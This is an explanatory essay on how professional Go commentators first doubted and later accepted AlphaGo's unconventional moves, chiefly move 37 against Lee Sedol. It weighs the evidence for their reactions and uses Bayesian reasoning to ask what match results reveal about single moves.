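# How professional Go players reassessed AlphaGo's unconventional moves

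## Go, its professional judges and the AlphaGo matches

AlphaGo is a computer program built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, to play the board game Go. In 2016 and 2017 it beat the best human players in the world. Along the way it made several moves that professional players first took for mistakes and later accepted. The best known is move 37 of its second game against the Korean champion Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. It is hard to interpret the professionals' change of mind without some knowledge of the game, the people who had always judged it, and how the program picked its moves.

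### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross, with Black going first. Stones never move once placed, but a stone or connected group with no empty point next to it is captured and removed from the board. Capture is mostly a threat, and players usually win by walling off territory, meaning empty areas that the opponent can't profitably enter.

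Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points in compensation, known as komi. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) recount in *The Game Is Not over Yet* that until the 20th century, players instead balanced the advantage by swapping colours over several games. Komi has since ranged from 2.5 to 8 points, and is now 7.5 under Chinese rules and 6.5 under Japanese rules. The half point prevents ties, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by thirty. Ideally, komi would equal the exact value of the first move, but nobody can calculate it.

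Players number the lines of the board from the edge inwards. Territory is easiest to make in the corners, where two edges already serve as walls, then along the sides, and hardest to make in the centre. Most opening stones therefore go on the third or fourth line. A stone on the third line is low enough to secure the points beneath it. A stone on the fourth line holds the edge less firmly but gains influence, which *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) defines as the effect of stones on the areas around them. Baker and Fan add that nobody can measure influence exactly. It may lead to territory, to an attack on a weak group fifty moves later, or to nothing. They also quote a players' saying that the fourth line is for influence, the third is for territory, and the second leads only to defeat.

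The saying doesn't cover the fifth line. Conventional teaching held that a stone that high secures too little territory, because the opponent can slip in under it on the third line and take the side anyway.

The British Go Association's *Meanings of some Japanese Go Terms* defines a shoulder hit as a play diagonal to an opposing stone. Players normally place it on the side facing the centre. According to Go Magic's teaching page *Katatsuki*, the move is meant to reduce what the opposing stone might grow into without attacking it directly. A shoulder hit against a third-line stone is played on the fourth line, but one against a fourth-line stone is played on the fifth, and the opponent can then crawl along underneath and take a deeper strip of territory than the side usually yields.

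Go players name corner points by their distance from the two nearest edges, so the 4-4 point lies on the fourth line from both, and the 3-3 point is one step diagonally closer to the corner. A joseki is an established sequence of moves in a corner that leaves both sides with a roughly equal result. A joseki that is fair in its corner can still be the wrong choice for the board as a whole. The judgment that the result is equal comes from strong human players, who compared one side's territory with the other's influence in the final position and agreed that the trade was even.

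### Why the professionals had the last word

Those strong players were professionals, who are ranked from 1 dan to 9 dan. Amateurs have a separate scale that climbs from about 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then through the amateur dan grades. Lee Sedol turned professional at 12 and had won 18 international titles by 2016. When two players are far apart in strength, the weaker one takes a handicap of extra stones placed on the board before play starts.

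In principle no one needs their opinion. Go involves no chance and no hidden information, so every position has a definite result under perfect play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper in which DeepMind introduced AlphaGo, write this as an optimal value function, v\*. At the end of a game, v\* is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Anywhere earlier,

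v\*(s) = max over legal moves a of [ −v\*(s after a) ].

The value of a position s to the player to move equals the value of the best available move. The minus sign reflects that the opponent moves next. A move is then a mistake exactly when it turns a won position into a lost one. If v\* measures points instead, a mistake is any move that loses points.

But it is hard to compute. Silver and colleagues estimate that a typical game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each, or roughly 10^360 possible sequences. For chess, they estimate 80 moves with 35 choices at each, or roughly 10^123 sequences. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen put the number of legal positions on a full-size Go board at about 2 × 10^170, compared with about 10^80 particles in the observable universe, and note that the largest boards anyone had solved had 30 points.

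Professionals can often work out whether a group in the corner lives or dies, and the late endgame allows exact mathematics, but opening moves are harder to judge. Their effects appear a hundred moves later, after both players have made many other choices, good and bad. Winning the game doesn't prove that the opening moves were good either, because, as Egri-Nagy and Törmänen observe, the winner has usually made many mistakes too, though fewer than the loser.

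The players with the best judgement decided whether an opening move was good, and until 2016 those were the top professionals. Computer programs were still weaker. In 2012 and 2013, Zen and Crazy Stone beat 9-dan professionals, but only with handicaps of four or five stones.

Even the highest authority available can be wrong. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe principles that masters handed down to their pupils and that no one had the strength and perseverance to disprove. They were writing in 2020, with the hindsight provided by the programs' evaluations, but the point holds without it. If every strong player shares the same false belief about the opening, none of them loses games to the others because of it, so competition gives them no reason to drop it.

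### How the program chose a move

Silver and colleagues describe the version of AlphaGo that played in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later was stronger but similarly combined a way of proposing moves, a way of judging positions, and a search that used both.

The proposals came from a policy network, a neural network that processes the board much as an image program processes a picture and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the human player's move in about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on the online KGS Go Server. The players held server ranks of 6 to 9 dan, so they were mostly strong amateurs. The network predicted the move correctly in 57% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.

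DeepMind then improved a copy of that network through self-play, in which the copy played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but this failed because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share a result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions. DeepMind then generated over 30 million new positions by self-play, each from a different game. The finished network estimates the likely result if the program's own improved policy played both sides from that position, rather than v\*, the result under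 perfect play. A program's win rate for a position is an estimate of this kind. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that a perfect player would rate every position at 0%, 50% or 100%.

During a game, a tree search put these parts together. The search ran a great many simulated lines of play from the current position, and at each step of each line it followed the move with the highest total of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

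Q is the average evaluation of the lines that have gone through that move so far, P is the move's probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. When N is small, the choice of move depends mainly on P. A move with a probability of 40% starts with a bonus 400 times as large as that of a move at 0.1%. As N grows, the bonus shrinks and Q determines the choice.

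When a line reached a position new to the search, AlphaGo averaged two scores for that position. One came from the value network. The other was the result of a rollout, in which a much faster and cruder policy played the game out to the end. AlphaGo then used the average to update Q for every move in the line. When time ran out, it played the move that the search had visited most.

The P in that formula came from the original network, which was trained to imitate people. DeepMind also tried the stronger copy, but the original worked better in the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrates on a single one. AlphaGo in 2016 therefore started from a prediction of what a good human player would do. It would play a move that no human would choose only if its evaluations outweighed the move's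 very low starting probability.

The all-or-nothing reward also affected AlphaGo's style. A program trained only to win gets no extra reward for a large margin, so when AlphaGo is ahead it may play a slack move, which gives up points but lowers the risk of losing. Such a move looks like an error to a professional who counts points.

AlphaGo's search produces visit counts, win rates and an expected continuation, but no reasons for its moves. People have to interpret these outputs themselves, and sometimes the outputs are enough to make sense of a move. In one informal game, the European champion Fan Hui answered AlphaGo's move one way, but in his commentary afterwards he preferred the reply that the program's search had predicted.

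### The matches

| Date | Opponent | Score for AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 | Fan Hui, 2 dan, European champion | 5–0 |
| 9–15 March 2016 | Lee Sedol, 9 dan | 4–1 |
| 29 December 2016 – 4 January 2017 | Leading professionals online, mostly in very fast games, under the name "Master" | 60–0 |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie, 9 dan, ranked first in the world | 3–0 |

Fan also played five quicker informal games and won two, though both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

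In October 2017, Silver and Hassabis announced a successor to AlphaGo that learned without any human games, starting from random play and training only against itself (*AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo as software, but its papers contained enough detail for open-source projects to rebuild it, spreading the self-play over many volunteers' computers. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen used two of these programs, Leela Zero and KataGo, and found KataGo clearly stronger. KataGo estimates the score as well as the win rate, and players now use it widely to review games. The tools took a while to reach ordinary players. In early 2019, students on a university course that Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe could watch their instructor demonstrate one analysed game from a single dedicated computer. By the second half of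 2020, the server they played on had instant analysis built in. Commentators in March 2016 had no such tools, so they had to assess strange moves using their own judgement and the rest of the game.

### Three different claims

Accounts of AlphaGo's strange moves tend to run three claims together.

AlphaGo was stronger than the professionals judging it. Strength is measured by results over many games, so a stronger program can still play a fair number of bad moves, as long as its opponents play more or worse ones.

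A particular move was good if no other move in that position would have led to a better result. A weak player can find a good move that a very strong player misses.

Professionals came to understand why the move was good, which takes more than agreeing with the program. Someone who understands a move can give a reason for it and recognise a similar-looking position where it would fail. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen wrote four years after the Lee Sedol match that more and more players were copying the programs' moves without properly understanding them. These players trusted the moves because the programs were strong, and could not have said what the moves were for.

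## What commentators and players said about move 37

DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui at the end of January 2016, six weeks before the match in Seoul. Most professionals still thought Lee Sedol would win easily. Hyung Gu Lynn of the University of British Columbia, writing when AlphaGo already led 2–0, recalled that the top players, including Lee, had expected an overwhelming human victory. *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) mentions news reports that Lee first predicted he would win 5–0, then lowered this to 4–1 after learning how the program worked. In the documentary *AlphaGo* (2017), transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, Lee says that Fan Hui, AlphaGo's opponent in October, was not at his level, and that a few months were too short for the program to catch up. In *8 years later*, a reflection for Google's blog, he admitted that he had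 taken the match for a casual experiment.

A few people were more careful when *Nature* asked them for predictions in January 2016. Their predictions appear in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Fan Hui said that if nobody had told him, he might have taken AlphaGo for a real person, a little strange but very strong. Toby Manning, who refereed Fan's match, couldn't tell from the moves which side was the computer, but he noticed that AlphaGo played calmly and seemed reluctant to start fights.

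AlphaGo had a reputation for solid, human-looking play, and its openings impressed people least. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional, gave the English commentary in Seoul with Chris Garlock, managing editor of the American Go E-Journal. In an interview with the journal on 11 March 2016, Redmond said that AlphaGo's openings against Fan Hui had been too orthodox, and too simple for Black, who has to play more aggressively to make up for the large komi. The professional An Younggil thought the program was strongest in the second half of the game. A reader in the forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0* took this to mean that Lee might build an early lead and AlphaGo would have to catch up.

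When a stronger player makes an odd move in the opening, a professional wonders what he has missed, but he dismisses such a move as an error if it comes from a player whose openings he thinks are mediocre.

Lee lost the first game on 9 March, which proved the forecasts wrong but did less to change views of AlphaGo's style. Redmond found its play that day strong but not original. Jiang Zhujiu, another 9-dan, told Zhu Shiqi (2016) of Phoenix News that he had thought the computer might win a game, but that it would be the fifth, because the computer would need time to learn. He also called Lee's errors strange for a player of Lee's level.

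*古典的胜利* ("A classical victory"), a 2016 column in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, describes the mood on the Chinese broadcasts of that first game, played the day before move 37. When AlphaGo made a quiet extension at move 80, people groaned and jeered at it as a slow move that only a machine would play. The columnist, an amateur following two video streams and a live game room, thought it looked just like the style of Lee Changho, a Korean champion. According to the column, many of the professionals invited to commentate joked, judged hastily and made fun of the machine, while Redmond, on YouTube, patiently laid out variations.

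### The position

Accounts differ on where AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game. Game records letter the columns from A to T, leaving out I, and number the rows from 1 to 19, starting at the bottom. Ken Regan's *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post from the day after the game, uses a replay to place Lee's previous stone at Q11 and AlphaGo's move at P10. Column P is the fifth line from the right-hand edge, and P10 is diagonal to Q11 on the side facing the centre, which matches descriptions of the move as a shoulder hit on the fifth line. The web page *Move 37* gives K10, but that is the centre of the board, on the tenth line from every edge, so it can't be a fifth-line move.

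AlphaGo, playing Black, already had 18 stones on the board, several of them in the lower right. Redmond thought P7 was the more normal move. It would have supported those stones and prepared a further move at R8 to contest White's claim to the right side. AlphaGo instead played P10, which left the stones without that support.

Regan, a computer scientist who has measured the quality of chess champions' play, first thought P10 was a beginner's move. He expected White to answer at Q10 and firm up the whole right side, which is the textbook objection to a fifth-line shoulder hit.

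Professionals did not treat the objection as absolute, though. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* (2016), opened during the game, one poster recalled that the 9-dan Takemiya had made reducing moves as high as the sixth line when he was building a huge centre. The poster thought Takemiya would approve of move 37. Takemiya accepted that his opponent would get fourth-line territory and bet that the centre would be worth more. AlphaGo's move was a similar bet, but the commentators saw no huge centre in that position.

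### The first minutes

Lee Sedol was on a smoking break when AlphaGo played move 37, so his absence was not a reaction to it. In the documentary, Lee goes out to smoke, AlphaGo chooses its move, and Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed its stones, puts it on the board. Fan Hui then waits to see how Lee will look when he comes back. In a popular but mistaken version of the story, Lee saw the move, got up in shock and went to wash his face. One poster in emeraldemon's thread repeated a joke about the face-washing, then checked the recording and added a correction that Lee had left before the move. An anniversary item by Gigaom also has him stepping out around move 36.

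Regan reports that Lee used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before replying. Fan Hui says in the documentary that Lee took more than 12 minutes, in a spot where a player would normally take one or two. Both figures may be right. Lee's clock started when the stone went down, while he was still outside, so Regan may be counting from then and Fan from Lee's return, though neither says so. By Regan's figure, Lee used about a sixth of his remaining time on this reply. That shows he found no obvious answer, but not that he thought the move was good, since players also think for a long time about how best to punish a bad move.

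On the English broadcast, one commentator called move 37 very surprising and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. The first remark is usually attributed to Redmond and the second to Garlock, a 3-dan amateur, which fits the accounts from that day. Later retellings sometimes swap the two, an easy slip because Redmond had also suspected an error. Regan, who was watching live, writes that Redmond took the move for a transmission error, doubting that his screen showed the point actually played.

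Some viewers also say that Redmond put the stone somewhere else on his demonstration board before accepting its actual position. Regan's account, written within a day, supports the suspicion but doesn't mention Redmond moving the stone. The detail is plausible but minor.

Redmond thought it likelier that someone relaying the moves had slipped than that AlphaGo had chosen P10. His suspicion shows how unexpected the move was, but very little about how bad it was, since he hadn't yet begun to judge it. The remark "I thought it was a mistake" came from an amateur, who was quite possibly talking about the relay, so it isn't a professional verdict on the move.

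The documentary includes a few more remarks from the commentary rooms, and none of the speakers condemns the move. One says that players don't normally make a shoulder hit on the fifth line, and another calls the move exciting and original. A third says that he wasn't expecting it and doesn't yet know whether it is good or bad. The film cuts between rooms, so the remarks may be out of order. Coconote's transcript doesn't label the speakers, but at least some of the voices must belong to Redmond and Garlock.

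In the film, Fan Hui describes move 37 as initially a big shock. He says that humans would never play such a move because "it's just bad", although he adds that nobody knows why. The more he looked at it, the more he felt that something had changed. He reasoned that a move people might think was bad could still make sense for AlphaGo, and he came to see it as the stone that made all the earlier ones work together, like a network.

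When he spoke to a reporter in the hotel after the game, he described understanding the move sooner. He said he hadn't known what to make of it for about ten seconds, and then he saw how it fitted with the 18 black stones already on the board. He called it beautiful several times.

Fan is the only professional known to have changed his mind during the game, so later accounts rely heavily on his testimony. However, he gave it after AlphaGo had won, and no recording captures the ten seconds in which he changed his mind. He had spent the previous five months advising DeepMind and playing against the program every day. This made him better placed than anyone else in the building to recognise what AlphaGo was doing, but it also made him part of the team's effort, and he had already learned the consequences of assuming that the program was wrong.

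The harshest reported reaction to move 37 has the thinnest evidence. Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan, and other Chinese professionals supposedly laughed at it. The claim comes from a post in emeraldemon's forum thread, written about an hour after another poster had announced the result. The writer had seen unnamed people elsewhere describe a broadcast in which Gu Li and others laughed at a move and rated it worthy of a 4- or 5-dan professional, and he asked whether this was the same move. Someone replied 26 minutes later that Gu Li and the others might have to re-evaluate their criticism, apparently assuming that it was.

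Wenhui Bao's description of the first game makes the laughter easy to believe but doesn't confirm it. The insult, if Gu Li delivered it, was fairly mild. A 4-dan professional is a very strong player by ordinary standards, so Gu Li would have been calling the move second-rate rather than a blunder.

Retellings tend to blend three different reactions into one. Sorted by what each person apparently meant, the professionals on record are these:

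| Reaction | Professionals on record | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This must be an error | 1: Redmond, who suspected the relay | Regan, a live viewer, writing the next day |
| I can't tell whether it is good | 1 by name: Fan Hui, for about ten seconds; an unidentified commentator in the film, possibly Redmond | Fan's own recollection; edited footage |
| It is bad by known theory | 1 first-hand: Fan Hui; 1 second-hand: Gu Li, with an unknown number of colleagues | Fan's own recollection; forum hearsay |

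As far as the written record goes, the familiar claim that "the professionals" thought move 37 was a mistake rests on these three named professionals, two of whom spoke for themselves. Fan appears twice because his two accounts of his first reaction differ. There were certainly others, since broadcasters had hired professionals to commentate in Korean, Chinese and Japanese, and many of them must have said something when AlphaGo played the move.

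Nobody in the table backed up a negative judgement with a sequence of moves in which White comes out ahead. The only concrete refutation from that day or the next is Q10, from Regan, who was describing his own first impression. The objections were to the kind of move it was. Professionals had learned that such moves were poor, and in the first few minutes they had no time to work out whether this one was an exception.

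### The verdicts after the game

Most professionals already knew who had won when they gave a considered opinion, and only a few brief comments date from before then. According to a poster in emeraldemon's thread, the 9-dan Kim Myungwan told viewers of the American Go Association's stream around move 150 that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps in not starting a ko (a fight in which the players take turns recapturing the same point) at the top. The poster found it rather scary that Lee could play like that and still lose. If Kim was right, some of AlphaGo's moves were presumably better than they looked, but this doesn't show that move 37 was one of them, since AlphaGo played about a hundred others.

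The commentators couldn't agree on who was ahead. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said afterwards that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about the midpoint, while the professionals still couldn't tell, as the American Go E-Journal reported in *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). His team had relied on the professionals' assessments and wasn't very confident either. If strong players can't tell who is winning at move 100, their opinions of move 37, favorable or not, can't have been very firm.

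Redmond's tone at the press conference was quite different from his first reaction. Conn quotes him as "very, very impressed" by innovative and dangerous-looking moves that AlphaGo then made work. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the company's running account of the match, reports that he praised the great beauty of the opening. He had known AlphaGo for its middle game and endgame, and now it could play the beginning as well. His comment about the dangerous-looking moves judges them by their results, though, and such moves can work either because they are sound or because the opponent answers them badly.

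Yoo Changhyuk, a 9-dan who commentated in Korean, explained Lee's loss in the second game without mentioning the shoulder hit at move 37. Google quotes him as saying that Lee had tried to agitate AlphaGo in the first game, and had played safe in the second and headed for the endgame. There Lee made mistakes in byo-yomi, the one-minute periods a player gets after using up his main time, and Yoo thought these had cost him the game. This explanation doesn't depend on whether move 37 was good. The move may have contributed indirectly, because Lee spent a quarter of an hour answering it and had less time later, but Yoo didn't draw that connection.

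After the second game, on 10 March, Lee said that he was speechless. He admitted a very clear loss, said that he had never felt he was leading, and thought that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game. In reports of the press conference he is talking about the whole game, though writers often attach these words to move 37. He soon revised his view. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, a report on all five games, he said after the third game that he had missed chances in the second, which is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo having played almost perfectly. He was probably being generous on 10 March, when he had just lost for the second day running to a program he had expected to beat easily.

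On 11 March, a rest day, after a night to reflect and another look through the first two games, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that move 37 "really took me by surprise" and had probably surprised Lee too. He was fascinated by how the program had arrived at it. One of the programmers had told him that AlphaGo's initial estimate gave the move a tiny probability. Redmond said that he still didn't really understand the mechanics, but he admired the program's ability to search beyond the moves it would usually favour. He called the game as a whole exquisite.

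He did not yet say that the move was good, or what it was good for. He said Lee had had a pretty good chance until the middle game, but then played a few slack moves that let AlphaGo build up a lead almost before anyone noticed. In about a day, the most frequently cited professional witness to move 37 had gone from doubting that the stone was in the right place to admiring the program that put it there.

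Anders Kierulf, who makes Go software, tried to explain move 37 in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), after watching Redmond's commentary live and Kim Myungwan's the next morning. He linked it to earlier unusual moves. At move 13 AlphaGo had played at the top, where professionals would have extended along the bottom first. At move 15 it had played a peep (a threat to cut between two stones), which players usually save until much later. Kierulf argued that move 29 and the "creative shoulder hit" at 37 then made the whole plan work, and he counted that Black ended up with about 10 points of territory in the area.

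This explanation is close to what Fan Hui had said about the stones connecting, but it adds move numbers. The person who gave it also knew how the game ended. Black had those 10 points at the end, after both players had made many more choices, and another sequence might have produced 5 points or 20.

Regan's post has the same difficulty, though he was more open about it. He noted that Lee never played Q10, the move Regan had expected. Lee answered at P11, apparently because he felt he had to defend the area above, and by the closing stage Black had pushed White's boundary on the right back by two lines. That suggests the textbook reply was less attractive than it looked. Yet Regan did not think P10 had won the game. An expert commentary he consulted had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Regan thought the damage was psychological, and compared it to Garry Kasparov playing well below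 his usual level against the chess computer Deep Blue.

Regan also wondered who, apart from AlphaGo, could now check the human commentators' opinions. Chess programs had already found many errors in classic commentaries on famous games. Go had no such check yet, so human commentators were left to judge a move by a program that had just beaten the best of them twice.

### From one move to a general lesson

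The English broadcast of the third game, on 12 March, opened with a long discussion of move 37 (P10), in which a member of the AlphaGo team explained how the program had chosen it. The next day the Korean 9-dan Song Taegon said, in remarks that Google published, that people had started to rethink moves they used to regard as undesirable or bad. He didn't list the moves or say that they had turned out to be good.

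People quickly became willing to give AlphaGo the benefit of the doubt, at least at Google. Google's summary of the fifth game, on 15 March, says that one of AlphaGo's early moves looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective. Five days earlier, an odd-looking move had made people suspect that it had been relayed incorrectly. But Redmond said that move 48 of the fifth game looked like a mistake, and the British Go Association reports that he estimated AlphaGo's error in the lower right lost about 5 points. His praise of the second game is more credible because he was still willing to call a move bad when he thought it was.

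A Wenhui Bao columnist, writing on 16 March and mainly about the first game, complained that spectators had gone from groundless arrogance to equally groundless submission. The columnist said that professionals and amateurs had reversed their opinions on who was ahead, and on whether people or machines were better, without taking time to study the position. If that is right, the later enthusiasm for AlphaGo's moves is no better evidence of their quality than the earlier mockery, because in both cases people were judging a move by who had made it.

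In September 2016, DeepMind published detailed commentaries on all five games by Fan Hui, Zhou Ruiyang and Gu Li (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries*). The three professionals had access to the assessments AlphaGo made during the games. Fan said that the group had found the program's ideas exciting and inspiring, and that AlphaGo was free of human biases. If the story about the laughter is true, Gu Li went from mocking the move to helping write DeepMind's account of it in six months, but that story still depends on one forum post.

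Most people's knowledge of move 37 now comes from an even later source, the 2017 documentary. In it, Lee says that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that merely calculates probabilities, and that this move persuaded him it was creative. He said nothing like this at the press conference on the day of the game. He may well have thought so at the time, but the film-makers knew how important the move was to their story and very likely asked him about it.

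In the same film, a member of the AlphaGo team says the professional commentators were almost unanimous that no human player would have chosen P10. A professional could believe that without having an opinion on whether the move was good, so the remark doesn't show that the commentators agreed it was bad.

The quotes that survive consistently favour dramatic reactions. The second game lasted nearly five hours, with commentary in several languages, and perhaps a minute of that commentary still circulates widely. Reporters and film-makers kept the gasp and the word "mistake" because those made the best story once AlphaGo had won. A commentator who calmly said that the move looked playable was less likely to be quoted. The live remarks are still the most honest evidence available, because the commentators did not know the result, but they had only a minute or two to react and an audience to entertain.

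Commentators also described the move as more decisive with each retelling. The British Go Association's report describes a very even game all the way through, but says a few lines later that the move was apparently the turning point. The day after the game, Redmond said that the move had surprised him, and blamed the loss on slack moves that Lee made later. By 2020 he and Garlock had written a book on AlphaGo's games, and an announcement in the American Go E-Journal quotes it as calling this "the move heard 'round the go world" and saying that to call it shocking would be an understatement.

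## What winning the matches could show about single moves

Lee Sedol resigned the second game after 211 moves, 106 of them AlphaGo's. Anyone who calls move 37 the turning point credits one of those 106 moves with the win, and it isn't obvious how much credit it deserves. Chris Maddison, a Toronto PhD student who worked on AlphaGo, says in University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that it is generally quite hard in Go to decide which moves are decisive, and equally hard to work out which of the program's weaknesses lost it a game.

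AlphaGo's self-play training avoided having to judge each move separately by rewarding all of the winner's moves, including the bad ones. This worked because bad moves are slightly more common in lost games than in won ones, and the difference adds up over a huge number of games. The five games in Seoul were too few for spectators to judge single moves this way.

### One win, one move

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. A professional sees an odd opening move and puts the chance that it is a mistake at 80%. The player who made it will win 60% of the time if the move is good and 55% of the time if it is a mistake. The gap is small because an opening mistake usually costs only a few points, and both players still have about a hundred moves in which to make worse ones. The player then wins the game. By Bayes' rule,

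P(mistake | win) = (0.80 × 0.55) / (0.80 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.44 / 0.56 ≈ 0.79.

So one win lowers the professional's estimate from 80% to about 79%, and a loss would have raised it to about 82%. To have a good chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 55% one, you'd need roughly 1,500 games with the move and another 1,500 with the alternative. Lee and AlphaGo never came close to repeating a position like the one at move 37. Their second and fourth games shared the longest opening of any two, and it lasted only 11 moves.

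A win is stronger evidence when the suspected mistake is severe. If the mistake would have cut the player's chances of winning to 10%, the same calculation lowers the professional's confidence that the move was a mistake from 80% to 40%. But this only works if the opponent knows how to punish the mistake. An opponent who has never seen the move and is playing against the clock may not find the punishment, and then a bad move and a good one lead to similar results.

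A win also gives weaker direct evidence about a single move when the player is stronger. If a dominant player wins 98% of games after a good move and 97% after a mistake, one more win leaves the professional's estimate at 80%, to the nearest percentage point. AlphaGo, for example, won its fifth game against Lee despite making a mistake in the lower right.

A move also can't win a game by itself. A player's own moves can keep or spoil a position's value under perfect play, but only the opponent's mistakes can improve it. However good move 37 was, AlphaGo still needed Lee to make a mistake. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed the second game with KataGo and found that AlphaGo, playing Black, made its largest single gain at move 50, which Lee played.

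### Who is more likely to be right

Results did change professionals' minds, for a good but less direct reason. When a professional calls one of AlphaGo's moves a mistake, their assessments of the position differ. The professional is probably right if the program is the weaker player, but should be less sure if it is stronger. A run of wins is good evidence about which of them is stronger, even though each win is poor evidence about any one move.

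The invented example can include this too. According to Maddison, professionals who had studied the Fan Hui games gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game against Lee. Suppose one of them thinks there is a one-in-six chance that AlphaGo is stronger than the people judging it. If it is, it will beat Lee 75% of the time, and 30% of its surprising moves will be mistakes. If it isn't, it will beat him 10% of the time, and 90% of its surprising moves will be mistakes. Averaging the two possibilities gives the same 80% as before. The match then goes as it did in March 2016:

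| After | Chance that AlphaGo is stronger | Chance that a surprising move is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No games | 17% | 80% |
| Game 1 (win) | 60% | 54% |
| Game 2 (win) | 92% | 35% |
| Game 3 (win) | 99% | 31% |
| Game 4 (loss) | 96% | 32% |
| Game 5 (win) | 99% | 30% |

The example leaves out the possibility that the two players were about equal, which would make a professional's opinion change more slowly. Still, it shows how a professional could go from "probably a mistake" to "probably not" in a few days without learning anything about the move itself. On these figures, AlphaGo's win in the first game should already have made the commentators hesitate to call move 37 a mistake when AlphaGo played it the next day.

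The last column applies to every surprising move AlphaGo made, including the bad ones. It also can't fall below 30%, however often AlphaGo wins, because we assumed that 30% of a stronger program's surprising moves are errors. More wins might suggest a bigger gap in strength, and so a lower error rate, but finding the actual rate requires examining the moves.

### 4–1, 60–0 and 3–0

The three results differ a lot as evidence of strength. A player exactly as good as Lee would score 4–1 or better against him about 19% of the time, so the Seoul match didn't prove that AlphaGo was better than Lee, let alone better than every other professional. The match was much stronger evidence against the forecasts, because with a 10% chance in each game, AlphaGo would have won four or more of the five about once in 2,200 matches.

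Professionals drew different conclusions from the match result. An Younggil and his co-writer David Ormerod decided after the third game that AlphaGo was stronger than any known human player. After the fifth game, Lee told a Korean reporter that AlphaGo played very well but was not at the level of a god of Go. He said he had let playing a machine affect him emotionally. If that cost him games, the score partly reflects how he coped emotionally.

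Ke Jie, the young Chinese player ranked first in the world, wasn't persuaded either. Sun (2017), in *The Alpha and Omega of Go*, quotes his social media post: "Even though AlphaGo defeated Lee, it can't defeat me." The boast was brash but not unreasonable, since Ke was ranked above Lee and AlphaGo had lost to Lee once.

AlphaGo's 60–0 online run as "Master", around New Year 2017, settled whether it was stronger than its opponents. An equally matched player would win all 60 games less than once in a billion billion attempts. The score implies, with 95% confidence, that Master would have won at least 95% of similar games against similar opponents. The main reservation is that most of the games were very fast, and as Sun notes, machines have an advantage when both sides must move quickly.

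Ke lost two of the 60 games. He wrote on Weibo that people had spent thousands of years practising and improving, and now "the computer is telling us that it's all wrong". He also said he had one last move that he hadn't been able to use against Master. The results didn't justify so despairing a conclusion. Losing shows that a player went wrong somewhere, but a few errors per game would be enough to lose every time to an opponent who made fewer.

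Players changed their opinion of Master's moves as they changed their opinion of the program. Master often played the early 3-3 invasion, and Sun reports that players at first thought it must have lost its mind, then couldn't stop raving about its methods once it had won every game. But a perfect record is a poor basis for judging a particular habit such as the invasion, because Master's results were the same whether or not it played the move.

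By May 2017, when Ke played AlphaGo in Wuzhen, expectations had reversed. Gu Li gave his friend Ke a 10% chance of winning even one of the three games. Sixteen months earlier, professionals had given AlphaGo about a 10% chance in each game.

If two players were equally strong, a given side would still win 3–0 one time in eight, so the score alone was weak evidence that the winner was stronger. But each player had three hours of thinking time, so the complaint that Master had only won blitz games did not apply to this match.

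Ke lost the first game by half a point and said afterwards that he was "fully convinced". He said AlphaGo had still been close to human the year before but had now become a god of Go. He singled out its 54th move, which had shocked him because no human would play it, though he later worked out that it was good. Other professionals had also changed their minds about move 37 after a loss. Sun's account doesn't include Ke's explanation of what made the 54th move good, so we can't tell how much of his new opinion came from studying the position and how much from losing the game.

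The second game was Ke's best. DeepMind's team said that all his moves had matched AlphaGo's evaluations, though this can't have been true of the whole game, since he resigned after 155 moves. Yang Rong, his former team captain, thought that Ke had a real chance but that his emotions were in turmoil. Ke said that he used to think he knew 50% of the truth of Go, and now felt that he knew about 2%. Someone who judged his moves by the result would have dismissed a long stretch of play that was superb by AlphaGo's evaluations.

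In the third game, the veteran champion Nie Weiping arrived at the commentary stage at move 38 and announced that AlphaGo, playing Black, had already won. He may have seen this on the board, but by the third game anyone could have correctly predicted an AlphaGo win before the first move.

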